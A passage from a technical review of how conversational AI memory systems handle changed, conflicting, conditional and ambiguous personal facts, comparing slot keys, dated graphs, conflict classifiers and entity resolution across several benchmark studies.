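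Updating the memory helped more in later sessions. It did not help in second sessions, where perplexity on replies that drew on memory was 4.49 with updating and 4.44 with a memory that only added sentences. By the fifth session, perplexity was 5.31 with updating and 5.73 with the add-only memory. People who chatted with the systems over five sessions rated how well each one remembered them from 0 to 100. The average rating was 56.6 with updating, 50.3 with the add-only memory, and 36.4 with no memory.

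Some pairs of sentences, such as "Back hurts but hasn't seen a doctor yet" and "receiving physiotherapy at the hospital", should be combined into one new sentence, but none of the operations can do this. Such cases made up only about 1% of the pairs. Comparing sentences in pairs can also miss facts that depend on each other. If a doctor bans alcohol because of a stomach infection, the ban should be removed from memory when the infection clears, but the classifier may label the two sentences as unrelated.

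The number of comparisons is a bigger obstacle, because each takes about 80 milliseconds. Checking five new sentences against 200 old ones requires 1,000 comparisons, or 80 seconds if the system makes them one at a time. That delay is acceptable in an overnight job, but too long when the user is waiting for a reply.

Choi, On and colleagues (2023), in *Effortless Integration of Memory Management into Open-Domain Conversation Systems*, avoided this by training one model to read the whole memory together with a new fact. It outputs "append", "pass" or the old sentence to replace. They generated its 90,000 training examples automatically from Dialogue NLI. On Multi-Session Chat, the memory shrank from 118 to 70 entries per 100 turns, and the overlap between the chatbot's replies and human ones rose by a relative 4%. These results are only weak evidence of how well the system handles real changes.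 The sessions in that dataset are only about two days apart on average, as Bae and colleagues note, so few facts have time to change.

### Editing by language model

General language models can make the same decisions without special training. With Mem0's prompt, which *ElasticMem* (2026) reproduces, the model compares new facts with existing memories and decides for each new fact whether to add it, update an old entry, delete one, or change nothing. "Ana has moved to York" should update the entry about Leeds, while the neighbour's puppy should get a new entry.

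Whether Mem0 still does this depends on the release. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) told two versions that the cyclist Peter Sagan was with one team, and then that he was with another. Version 0.1.118 kept only the new team. Version 2.0.11, which responds to new statements only by adding entries, kept both and ranked the old team first in a search.

The older version had a less visible fault when Murshed ran it with the open model Qwen2.5-14B. Updates sometimes changed an entry's identifying label but not its text. The top search results were current for 91.3% of 150 facts when judged by their labels, but for only 57.3% when judged by their text. With a larger model, GLM-4.6, updates changed the text correctly, so the fault came from the combination of system and model.

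Editing an entry that holds several facts can also delete some that are still true. To avoid this, the *DyadMem* prompt instructs the model to list each detail of an old entry before deleting it, and to carry over the ones that are still true.

Some designs avoid permanent deletion. In *Verifiable Memory* (2026), an update creates a new version of an entry and keeps the previous one, and a deletion only marks the entry as deleted. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory with one current value for each key and a record of what each value replaced. If Mira later wrote, "I got that wrong, Ana is still in Leeds," such a memory could restore the earlier value instead of treating Leeds as a second move.

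Dated graphs apply the same idea to triples. The design behind the memory systems Zep and Graphiti stores facts as links between items, such as Ana and Leeds. When a link between Ana and York arrives, the system marks the link to Leeds as no longer valid but keeps it, so the agent could still tell Mira where her sister used to live.

Keeping old links is safe only if the search uses the marks showing which links are no longer valid. In Murshed's test, Graphiti marked the old fact in 157 of 179 replacements, but its default search did not use the marks, and the top result was current for 34.7% of the facts. When Murshed changed the search to rank valid links first, the figure rose to 83.3%.

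### One current value per key

All these methods require judging whether two facts concern the same thing. Deng and Sinchaisri studied a system that makes this judgement once, when it labels a fact, and afterwards only compares labels. It labels each fact about a changeable property with a slot key, such as "Ana, city". When a new fact arrives, the system looks for a current fact with the same key. If the values match, it only records that the fact has come up again. If they differ, the new fact replaces the old one as the current fact.

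On 3 March, the system stores Leeds under the key "Ana, city" with no end date. On 20 March, it receives York for the same key, so it gives Leeds an end date of 20 March and stores York as current from that date. Leeds remains in the history, but the system searches only current facts when it prepares a reply.

If a key starts with at most one current value, the rule keeps it that way, because every update with a new value closes the existing value, if there is one, and opens exactly one. For this to hold, the system must process updates one at a time, and no search can return results from a half-finished update.

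Deng and Sinchaisri stress that this is a guarantee about the memory and not about the truth. The single value under "Ana, city" can be wrong for several reasons:

- Ana may move again without Mira mentioning it.
- The system may label one fact "Ana, city" and the next "sister, home". Both cities then stay current, each as the only value of its own key.
- A fact about something else may get the key "Ana, city" by mistake and push York out.
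- An old message may arrive late, for example when Mira imports earlier chats. The rule would then close York and bring back Leeds.

Choosing keys is also difficult. If "Mira, job" can have only one value, the primary school will replace the bakery on 2 May, although Mira never said she was leaving the bakery and may keep both jobs for a while. In a test where people had two regular meetings each, a key that covered both kept the current value available for only 50% of queries. Giving each meeting its own key solved that problem, but very specific keys make changes harder to recognise.

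### What correct keys achieve

To test the rule, Deng and Sinchaisri generated messages about details such as meeting times, rooms and deadlines, most of which changed one to four times. They searched the memory with 1,200 unfinished messages, such as "the standup with Alex is at", and examined the memory block before any model wrote a reply. They counted a block as clean if it contained the current value, no stale value, and no value belonging to someone else with the same name.

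With correct keys, none of the 1,200 blocks contained a stale value. When the system ignored the keys, 70.3% of blocks contained one, usually next to the current value. Using the keys raised the share of clean blocks from 24.7% to 87.7%, and most of the remaining errors involved people who shared a name.

The difference would be smaller in a companion chatbot, because 80% of the facts in the test changed at least once, whereas most of what Mira says about herself will stay true for years. Reweighting the results for a memory in which 70% of facts never change raised the share of clean blocks without keys to 60.3%, still well below 87.7%.

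The search's ranking method mattered much less. A standard keyword search limited to current facts, with the names of the people in the conversation added, produced 87.3% clean blocks. This is a good reason to fix the stored facts before switching to a better search.

### Missed matches and false matches

Real keys contain errors, so Deng and Sinchaisri deliberately added two kinds of error. In a missed match, two versions of a fact get different keys, and in a false match, a fact gets the key of something unrelated.

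| Error rate | Missed matches: blocks with a stale value | Missed matches: clean blocks | False matches: current value lost | False matches: clean blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 87.7% | 0% | 87.7% |
| 5% | 10.0% | 79.7% | 6.1% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 19.3% | 73.0% | 12.5% | 71.3% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 57.9% | 22.5% | 55.3% |

The two errors reduce the share of clean blocks by about the same amount, but a false match is harder for the chatbot to recover from. After a missed match, the block may contain both Leeds and York, so the model can still choose correctly. A false match leaves York only in the history, which the search does not cover, and nothing in the block suggests that it is missing.

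Names are a common cause of missed matches. In Murshed's tests on facts about public figures and organisations, a system that recognised people by their exact full names put the current value first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the figure fell to 16.9%. A system that also accepted similar spellings reached 71.4%. Mira may call the same person "Ana", "my sister" or "she", and accepting similar spellings would not help match the last two.

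Messages that arrive out of order cause a different problem. When Deng and Sinchaisri shuffled the messages for 30% of the facts, the share of clean blocks fell from 87.7% to 74.7%. Ordering updates by message date instead of arrival date restored the original result, but this works only if the message dates are right. Murshed found the same trade-off. Replacement by order of arrival was unaffected by scrambled dates but fell from 97.2% to 47.2% when the arrival order was scrambled. Sorting the two closest results by date stayed at 92.5% with a scrambled arrival order but fell to 48.4% with scrambled dates.

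### Keys from language models

Deng and Sinchaisri next compared a hand-written rule with four language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The rule assigned a key only if it found a known name, a word for the property and a suitable value. They made the rule's task harder by having another small model reword the messages.

| | Rule | Four language models |
|---|---|---|
| Keys found | 80.7% | 98.0–99.6% |
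| Messages without a key, out of 1,268 | 245 | 5–25 |
| Messages under the wrong property | 0 | 13–93 |
| Current value lost | 4.7% | 27.5–34.2% |
| Clean blocks | 78.1% | 56.0–64.4% |

The models found nearly every key but produced worse memory blocks. Deng and Sinchaisri attribute this to wrong keys, most often because a model filed a room as a meeting. In Mira's case, a comparable error would be filing the city where Ana works as the city where she lives.

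The published counts do not fully support this explanation. The best of the four models, Qwen2.5-7B, filed only about 1% of the messages under the wrong property, yet 27.5% of its queries had lost their current value. In the earlier test, a false-match rate of 5% caused a loss of only 6.1%. Something else probably hid current values, perhaps the keys the model gave to the 48 messages outside these counts. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these models assigned keys poorly, but weaker evidence that wrong properties were the main reason.

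Asking a model to decide on each update, as Mem0 does, did not work better. Deng and Sinchaisri tried this on one version of the data, and the share of clean blocks ranged from 29.2% to 59.6% across the same four models.

All these tests gave the system a list of possible properties. Ordinary conversation has no such list, so Deng and Sinchaisri also used LongMemEval, where the model had to invent its own keys. They kept the 32 questions about changed facts whose old and new answers both appeared word for word in the user's messages.

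Qwen2-7B assigned 1,025 different keys to 1,198 messages and never gave the two versions of a fact the same key. When it was shown existing keys that resembled the new message, matches rose to two out of 32 (6.2%), but the share of keys that linked messages from unrelated questions rose from 4.2% to 29.4%. No other method tested matched more than two. In at least half the questions, one or both messages got no key, so comparing keys could not have matched them.

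Between 59% and 72% of the memory blocks contained a stale value, depending on the method. A keyword search that favoured recent messages and used no keys produced clean blocks 25.0% of the time, the same rate as the best system with keys. With only 32 questions, the margin of error is about ±16 percentage points, which is too wide to rank the methods. The results do show that small models rarely generate the same key twice.

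### When the old and new values appear together

A missed match would matter little if models always chose the newer of two values. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, using numbered statements and telling the models that higher numbers replaced lower ones. For each of 74 questions, they prepared two sets of four statements. One set contained the latest fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements.

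Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered every question correctly with the first set, which left out the outdated fact. When the outdated fact was included, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 wrong answers gave the old value. On a set of 100 questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% as the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens, although the retrieved text always included the latest fact.

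The test probably exaggerates the problem for personal facts. Its new "facts" are often false, such as a statement that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the old ones are often true. A model may therefore have given the old answer because it learned it in training, where it would not have learned a personal fact such as where Mira's sister lives.

Murshed used real changes to compare two systems that always returned the same first result, so a search test that checked only that result would have rated them as equal. One system had replaced the old values, and the other left them further down the list. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of 468 questions correctly with the first system and 32.7% with the second. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%.

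Adding the year to each statement removed almost all of the difference. Qwen2.5-14B then scored 98.3% with both systems, and GLM-4.6 scored 97.2% and 95.7%. This is the strongest evidence against the need for replacement, since showing dates takes almost no extra effort. However, the dates were all correct, and about 90% of the facts had changed only once. Dates also helped much less in Deng and Sinchaisri's tests of replies, where an instruction to use the most recent line barely improved a 7-billion-parameter model.

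### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Patel gave several OpenAI models LongMemEval's 78 questions about changed facts. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when it could read the relevant sessions in full, but 77% when it had to rely on its own notes, which it rewrote after each session. When given the whole history, leading models correctly answered every question about simple, explicit changes. Strong models can therefore easily recognise a simple change, such as York replacing Leeds, and most of the difficulty lies in keeping the right notes.

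Using a stronger model narrows the gap between notes and full sessions, from 27 points for GPT-4.1 to 15 for GPT-5.4, but Patel concludes that it does not eliminate the gap. The notes could hold only 300 characters, far less than a real persona memory would allow. Longer notes did not help in a further test with about 48 sessions per question, but that test used only GPT-4.1-mini and 25 questions. Some errors involved missing facts rather than outdated ones. When asked where someone called Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 answered that it had no information about her.

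Murshed tested a design in which a model read each new statement with the five most similar entries in memory and decided whether to keep, rewrite or delete each entry. With GLM-4.6 making the decisions, the top search result was current for 95.3% of 150 facts, compared with 85.3% for the smaller Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-14B also deleted facts about people whom the new statement did not mention, and for 13.3% of the facts no version remained among the results. When later statements used short names, GLM-4.6's score fell to 71.3% because the search often did not retrieve the entry that needed changing.

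GLM-4.6 did worse when it only had to decide which stored fact, if any, a new statement updated. The top result was current for 84.6% of questions, compared with 97.2% for exact name matching, which had the advantage of a list of all the names in advance. GLM-4.6 rarely merged unrelated facts but often failed to connect two versions of the same fact. Deng and Sinchaisri describe the opposite pattern for smaller models.

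None of these studies tested a leading model of late 2026 on assigning slot keys in ordinary conversation, so the 6.2% figure is not necessarily a limit on what such models can do. The evidence also comes mostly from generated messages or facts about public figures. Most of the changes studied were stated outright, which makes them easier to catch than changes a reader has to infer.

For a memory like Mira's, a cautious design would use slot keys only for a few properties that the developer can define in advance, such as the city where someone lives. For everything else, it would keep both versions and show their dates. If the system misses a match, the block contains both "Leeds, 3 March" and "York, 20 March", and a strong model can usually tell which is current. But even the strongest model can't choose York if a false match has hidden it.

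## Deciding whether two remembered facts conflict

Slot keys and dates help when Mira announces a change, but on 2 May she says only, "I start at a primary school on Monday." She doesn't say that her bakery job has ended, though it probably has, because few people work nights and then spend the day at a school.

A simple way to test for conflict is to have a classifier judge whether two sentences contradict each other. The pairs below show where this test fails. Only the first comes from Mira's conversations.

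| Earlier fact | Later fact | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| I work nights at a bakery. | I start at a primary school on Monday. | The new job probably ends the old one. |
| I'm a healthy person. | I've sprained my ankle. | Both are true. An injured person can still regard herself as generally healthy. |
| My favourite drink is coffee. | My favourite drink is mint tea. | Both are true, coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. |

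A classifier given only the sentences is unlikely to flag the two jobs, since a person can have both, but it may well flag the other pairs. If the system then deletes the older fact in each flagged pair, it keeps the job that has probably ended and loses two facts that are still true. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists an error, a change over time and a difference in context as possible reasons for a disagreement, and each needs a different remedy.

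### Changes the user never announces

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) call a case like the bakery an implicit conflict. A new statement, combined with ordinary knowledge of the world, implies that an earlier belief is false, but the user never negates or corrects it. Sometimes both statements concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In other cases a change in one attribute undermines another, as when a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg.

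The benchmark has 200 cases of each kind. A language model wrote an initial statement about one of 104 personal attributes, such as commuting or diet. Another wrote a later statement that made the first one false without mentioning it, and a third model call checked the pair. Members of the research team then reviewed every case and rejected those where the link was too loose. Each statement became a short conversation, which the team placed in a history of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens.

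Every case came with three questions. For the cyclist, they were roughly these:

- **Direct question:** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **False premise:** Since the user rides every day, can you write a maintenance plan for the bike?
- **Practical request:** Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for conflicts within one attribute and then for conflicts between linked attributes.

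| System | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 92.0 / 69.0 | 30.0 / 14.0 | 71.0 / 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 / 42.0 | 4.0 / 3.5 | 39.0 / 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 41.0 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 1.5 | 42.0 / 23.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 / 9.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 29.0 / 17.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 / 9.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 11.0 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
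| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 / 3.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 22.0 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| CUPMem | 91.0 / 89.0 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 32.0 / 43.0 | 68.0 |

The first five are language models that read the conversations directly, and the last three are memory systems built on GPT-4o-mini. Seven other systems, including Zep, scored between 2.6% and 14.6% overall.

The models did worst on questions that assumed the old fact was still true. Gemini-3.1-pro could usually identify a fact as out of date when asked directly, but when another question about the same case assumed the fact was still true, the model usually accepted that assumption. This weakness matters in practice because users often build assumptions into their questions.

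LightMem found the newer evidence for 77.5% of the false-premise questions but still answered 99% of those wrongly, so retrieval was only part of the problem. It had a chance to prevent these errors earlier, when it stored the new statement. The old statement was among the three entries closest to the new one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update.

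CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, files facts in a fixed set of slots, such as health and commuting. When a new fact arrives, a model predicts which other slots it might affect, so a broken leg prompts a check of the commuting entry. The system then keeps each old entry, marks it stale, replaces it, or marks the current value as unknown.

This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but on practical requests CUPMem did worse than Gemini-3.1-pro reading the whole history. Every case in the test contains a change, so a system that called every old fact outdated would get full marks on the direct questions. The scores therefore don't measure how often CUPMem discards facts that are still true.

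Later results vary greatly by model. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the linked-attribute cases into a test where an AI agent rejoins a team after an absence. With the best existing memory policy tested, Gemini-3-flash scored 70.3% and Qwen3.5-122B scored 30.0%. The paper's own method, which checks old memories when the agent returns, raised these scores to 88.8% and 52.3%. These scores can't be compared directly with the original ones because the test format changed. On a smaller set of cases, CUPMem scored 80.6% and the new method 58.9%, but CUPMem used four times as many tokens.

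### When the change is only probable

STALE treats some uncertain inferences as settled. In one example, a user has grown used to the pace of life in Portland and later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The expected conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could have found the scorpion while on holiday.

Mira's case is uncertain in the same way. She might keep a weekend shift at the bakery, or the school job might be two mornings a week. The memory should not record that she has left the bakery, but it should no longer list the night shifts as current.

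A very cautious system would do that. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a voice assistant in which only an explicit correction can replace a saved record. This protects the record from bad guesses, but Mira's bakery job would stay listed as current until she mentioned leaving. CUPMem's "unknown" label suits a case where the old value is clearly unsafe to rely on and nothing has replaced it. Mira's record needs a weaker label, such as "nights at a bakery; probably ended, unconfirmed since 2 May".

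How the chatbot uses that entry should depend on what she asks. Her hours don't matter if she wants a bread recipe, but they matter a great deal if she wants a sleep schedule for the coming week, so the chatbot should then ask whether she will still be working nights. Answering a short question is much less trouble for her than getting a schedule built around the wrong job. When the chatbot can't ask, it can choose something that works either way, such as an early evening reminder, which would suit both a night baker and someone who works school hours.

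Interviews with users of AI companions in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) give this approach some support. No participant argued against being asked before the companion used a memory, though they may not have wanted to be asked every time. One complained that the companion still considered them guarded even when they spoke openly, which is a good reason to keep inferences open to revision.

Benchmarks may not reward such caution. STALE accepts "possibly out of date" as an answer to its direct questions about an old fact, but it marks vague responses to its practical requests as wrong. A chatbot that asked Mira about her hours before writing the schedule might therefore get no credit.

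### Reviewing what depends on a changed fact

Suppose Mira confirms in June that she has left her job at the bakery. Other memory entries may have depended on that job. The system might have inferred that she sleeps during the day, and therefore advised her to phone her sister at five in the afternoon. Neither entry mentions a bakery, so a search for similar sentences could miss both.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, store links between such entries and follow them when something changes. The system works as follows:

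1. A language model compares the new statement with up to six old entries and decides whether it updates, contradicts, refines or repeats each one, is compatible with it at a different time, or is unrelated.
2. An entry that the new statement updates becomes "superseded". Here that is the bakery job.
3. The system follows the links from that entry. Anything the old fact supported, such as Mira's daytime sleep, becomes "needs verification". Anything that used the inference, such as the advice about phoning, becomes "historical only".
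4. When a question concerns the present, the search adds 0.12 to the score of an active entry and 0.04 to one that needs verification. It subtracts 0.10 from a historical entry and 0.22 from a superseded one. Questions about the past favour the older entries instead.
5. Before the model replies, a separate check looks for outdated assumptions in the question. If it finds one, it adds the old and current facts to the model's instructions.

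The chatbot keeps all the text, so it can still tell Mira where she used to work. The approach comes from truth maintenance systems, programs from the 1970s that recorded the reason for each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion when that reason no longer held.

Each of the 100 test cases had six old memories and three questions: one about the present, one about the past and one based on a false premise. PACMI answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative, a design based on the memory system A-Mem. All of the difference came from the false-premise questions, where PACMI scored 97% and the alternative 71%.

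The links may have contributed little to this. When Wang and colleagues stopped changes from spreading along them, errors rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Removing the check for outdated assumptions raised errors on false-premise questions from 3 to 50 out of 100. With only six old memories and five search results, the model usually received the relevant facts whether or not their labels were correct. Links might matter more in a store of several hundred entries, but the test cannot show whether they do.

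The bigger limitation is that the researchers supplied the links. A real system would have to infer that Mira's daytime sleep depends on her job, and *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the reliability of this kind of propagation as an open question. Recording the link when the system first makes the inference would probably be easier than reconstructing it months later.

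### Rewriting facts that only seem to clash

An older approach is to explain apparent contradictions instead of removing them. In *Commonsense-augmented Memory Construction and Management in Long-term Conversations*, Kim, Ong and colleagues (2024) objected to designs that remove outdated sentences, such as that of Bae and colleagues. Kim, Ong and colleagues argued that people behave differently in different settings, so facts that seem contradictory can describe the same person.

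The CAFFEINE system started with the facts in Multi-Session Chat. In one version, a model of everyday cause and effect first added inferences, such as "I want to stay awake" from "I drink coffee". These inferences produced far more apparent contradictions. A classifier flagged pairs of facts that it rated at least 80% likely to contradict each other. ChatGPT then read each flagged pair with the dialogue the facts came from, and either merged the two facts, rewrote each with more context, or left them unchanged.

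The method described a programmer who had lost a job as "a programmer who has recently been fired". It kept "I feel happy" and "I have been feeling quite stressed" separate, but specified that the happiness was about a baseball team's victory and the stress was about work. For the healthy person with the sprained ankle, it could produce "generally healthy; has a sprained ankle".

Another flagged pair was "I want to play with the dogs" and "I want to eat them". The second sentence came from a conversation about vegan cheese, and it seemed to conflict with the first only because it was stored without the context that showed what "them" referred to.

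ChatGPT labelled 65% of the flagged pairs as consistent in context and needing no change. Nobody checked that figure against human judgement, but if it is roughly right, deleting facts because the classifier flagged them would usually have removed something true.

The evaluation is now mainly of historical interest, since it used an early ChatGPT and measured how many words its replies shared with human ones. In fifth sessions, the score was 20.49 with the original facts, 21.43 after deleting both facts in each flagged pair, 21.60 after deleting only the older one, and 21.92 with CAFFEINE. Deleting the older fact thus achieved most of the improvement, and CAFFEINE's rewriting added only 0.3 points. Human judges who compared 50 replies preferred CAFFEINE's overall 67% of the time to those written after deleting both facts. They did not compare CAFFEINE with deleting only the older fact, which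 had scored higher than deleting both.

CAFFEINE also saves the rewritten sentences in place of the originals. If followed exactly as published, its algorithm loses some facts, because it removes every flagged fact at the start and puts back only those it processes in pairs. Repeated rewriting can also reduce a memory's usefulness. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents scored 43.2% with a memory that a model kept rewriting, 50.0% when the model could only add notes, and 76.6% with the raw records. Those memories held lessons from completed tasks, not personal facts, but the result is another reason to keep the original wording beside any new version.

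### Facts true only under conditions

In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested memory systems on three types of conflict. A dynamic conflict is a real change, such as a new job. In a static conflict, the user later says something false about a fact that cannot change, such as a birthplace. A conditional conflict involves preferences that hold at different times or in different settings, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening.

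The researchers simulated 12 users, each with about 52 sessions and 124 questions. They added similar facts about the users' friends and relatives as distractions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Memory system | Dynamic | Static | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36.0 | 26.4 | 71.2 |
| LangMem | 49.7 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Letta | 39.6 | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| MemOS | 37.9 | 43.8 | 84.5 |
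| Mem0 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 76.7 |
| Memobase | 40.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 |

LangMem was the best at handling changes to facts and the worst at keeping conditions such as "in the morning". Mem0 showed almost the reverse. One plausible explanation is that a system built to settle on one current value tends to discard conditions, but the study did not alter the systems to test this.

For dynamic conflicts, LangMem retrieved the right memory among its top three results 78.4% of the time but gave the right answer only 49.7% of the time. For most of the other systems, failing to retrieve the right memory at all was the more common problem.

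The static results are harder to interpret because the benchmark assumes that the earlier statement is true and the later one false, but in a real conversation the later one could be a correction. If Mira gave one birthplace in March and another in May, the chatbot should ask which is right. It would have to recognise the contradiction first, and no system recognised more than about 25% of the static contradictions. Memobase gave the expected value for 41.7% of these questions but recognised only 6.9% of the contradictions, so it gave many of those answers without recognising a conflict.

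The conditional scores probably overstate the systems' ability. Each question names a preference and asks when it applies, so a system only has to recall the condition, which is easier than applying it unprompted. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the same preference and request in two situations, only one of which called for using the preference. Both replies were appropriate in 3.6% to 18.3% of the 1,227 pairs, after excluding answers that hedged between two options. The models used the preference in both situations 71% to 92% of the time.

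In one case, a user who drank only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later, which counted as a failure. Some people with that preference would agree with Claude, so a few of these failures are debatable. But the pattern was too consistent across models for debatable cases to explain all of it.

Besides storing the condition with the fact, a system needs to distinguish lasting conditions from temporary ones. *Jarvis* gives the example of a user who usually spends forty dollars on snacks and one evening says "only sixty tonight". The assistant applies the sixty-dollar limit to that evening's order and leaves the usual forty dollars in the profile.

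### Deleting too readily or keeping too much

Deletion can remove facts that matter later. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) tested a rule that deleted archived memories, apart from diagnoses, if their status was neither ongoing nor historical. Only 42.3% of the deleted memories were safe to forget, and the rule removed 264 of the 617 memories that the system should never have forgotten. Medical records are an extreme case, but overwriting causes similar losses elsewhere. In the PACMI test, a system that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly.

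Keeping every version of a fact can also cause errors. In one of Murshed's tests of Mem0, the search gave priority to all stored versions of the fact in question. The top result was current 97.3% of the time, but outdated versions filled other places in the list, and the model answered only 57.3% of questions correctly. Merging the versions raised accuracy to 90.0%.

Users notice these failures too. One participant in *Before Bringing It Up* was role-playing a student whose grades had improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a weak student. Another wanted the AI not to remember a temporary mood, or to keep it for a week at most.

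Some designers keep old memories despite the clutter, because old information can show how a user has changed, as *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) explains. THEANINE, a 2025 system, deletes nothing and links memories by time and cause. *Memory as Metabolism* (2026) objects that this approach keeps material with no further use, such as someone's reasoning from three years ago about a problem they no longer have.

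For most personal facts, the better compromise is to keep a doubtful or outdated entry in the store but exclude it from ordinary searches, as the slot-key system does with a replaced value. If Mira mentions in June that she still works Saturday nights at the bakery, the system can then restore the entry with its original date and wording. Permanent deletion makes more sense for passing moods and for anything the user asks the chatbot to forget.

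## Facts about acquaintances and people who share a name

Two facts can conflict only if they are about the same person. On 2 May Mira says, "My neighbour Ana has a new puppy," and the memory already contains an Ana, Mira's sister. The system has to work out whether this Ana is the sister before it can decide whether the new fact changes an old one.

Zaitsev's self-or-other label does not distinguish the two women, because facts about both are "other". The label also doesn't record whose opinion a remark expresses. Suppose Mira adds, "My sister thinks I'm too tired to drive." The remark is about Mira, so its label is "self", but the opinion is Ana's and Mira may not share it. If the memory stores "Mira is too tired to drive", the chatbot will treat the opinion as something Mira said about herself.

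A store therefore has to record who made each statement, whom it concerns, and how those people are related.

| What Mira says | Whose statement it is | Whom it concerns | Who that person is to Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| My sister Ana is a nurse in Leeds. | Mira's | The first Ana | Sister |
| My neighbour Ana has a new puppy. | Mira's | The second Ana | Neighbour |
| My sister thinks I'm too tired to drive. | The first Ana's, as reported by Mira | Mira | Herself |

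The third remark doesn't name the sister, so the system can identify her only if it has stored the relationship. Pets also need their own entries, or a dog's age may end up in its owner's record.

### Two women under one name

If the system files both women under "Ana", the memory describes one person who is a nurse, lives in York and has a new puppy. This profile looks plausible, but when Mira asks for birthday ideas for her sister, the chatbot may suggest a dog bed because the other Ana has a puppy.

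Slot keys make the damage worse. Suppose Mira mentions that Ana the neighbour has moved to Hull. The system finds York as the current value under "Ana, city" and replaces it with Hull, so ordinary searches no longer return the true fact that Ana the sister lives in York.

The word "neighbour" is the best evidence that Mira doesn't mean her sister, since people rarely describe a sister that way. Other evidence is weaker. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes a memory that matches each mention to a stored person by how similar the names are, which other people and things are mentioned alongside them, and how close together in time the mentions are. In Mira's remark, the name is identical to her sister's, which favours the wrong match. The puppy has no connection with nursing, Leeds or York, and Mira last mentioned her sister six weeks earlier, but neither fact rules the sister out.

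A system can also correct its first guess later. After processing all the sessions, *ContextFact* has a language model reread the original dialogue behind each group of mentions. The model can then split a group that combines two people or join two groups that describe the same person. The phrase "my neighbour Ana" would give it a good chance of separating her from another woman named Ana.

Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues (2026) argue in *DISCERN* that a system should never merge similar names when it writes to memory. Their design, developed at Amazon for sales staff, keeps the invented companies Zephyron Cloud Solutions and Zephyron Cloud Systems as separate entries, with a link marking them as easily confused. It may create too many entries, such as a stray "Zephyron Cloud" from a hurried remark, but the system can inspect an extra entry later and rule it out. If the companies are merged and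 one's revenue is written into the other's record, their facts are much harder to separate.

The system collects the entries a question could refer to. If two or more remain after searching, it asks the user which one they mean. If none remains, or the right entry has no current value for what the user asked about, it declines to answer.

On 15 questions where the correct response was to ask for clarification, the system scored 80.0%, and none of the eight alternatives exceeded 40.0%. On 71 questions that tested whether facts about one company leaked into answers about another, it scored 81.7%, below the 90.1% scored by a model that repeatedly searched the original text. The system's advantage therefore came from asking, though 15 questions about invented companies are weak evidence of that advantage. The names in the paper's example also differ by a word, whereas the two Anas have the same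 name.

A remark like "Ana's coming for dinner on Friday" could refer to either woman, so asking Mira which Ana she means still seems right. The chatbot can ask when the answer matters, for example if Mira wants a menu. Until then, the memory can keep her exact words and list both women as possible referents.

### Relations spread over several turns

Mira gives Ana's name and their relationship in one phrase, "my sister Ana". *Dialogue-Based Relation Extraction* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced DialogRE, a dataset of 1,788 dialogues from the television comedy *Friends*, in which the evidence for a relationship is usually more scattered. Two annotators labelled pairs of people, places and other items with 36 types of relation, including sibling, neighbour, roommate and boss. Of the 10,168 labelled pairs, 2,100 have no relation.

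In one dialogue, a character asks Phoebe whether there is any sign of her brother. She replies that he is always late. The other character points out that she has met him only once, and Phoebe admits that "Frank's always late" just sounds like something a big sister would say. Nobody states that Frank is Phoebe's brother, so a reader has to infer it by connecting "your brother" in one turn with "he" in the next and "Frank" two turns later.

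This is typical of the dataset. In 65.9% of the pairs, the two items never appear in the same turn, and about 96% of the relations require information from more than one sentence. Only about half of the relations come with a word or phrase that clearly expresses them, such as "brother". Siblings have one in 80.5% of cases and neighbours in 71.2%, but acquaintances in general have one in 22.2%.

An extractor that reads one message at a time might therefore store "Frank is always late" without recording that he is Phoebe's brother.

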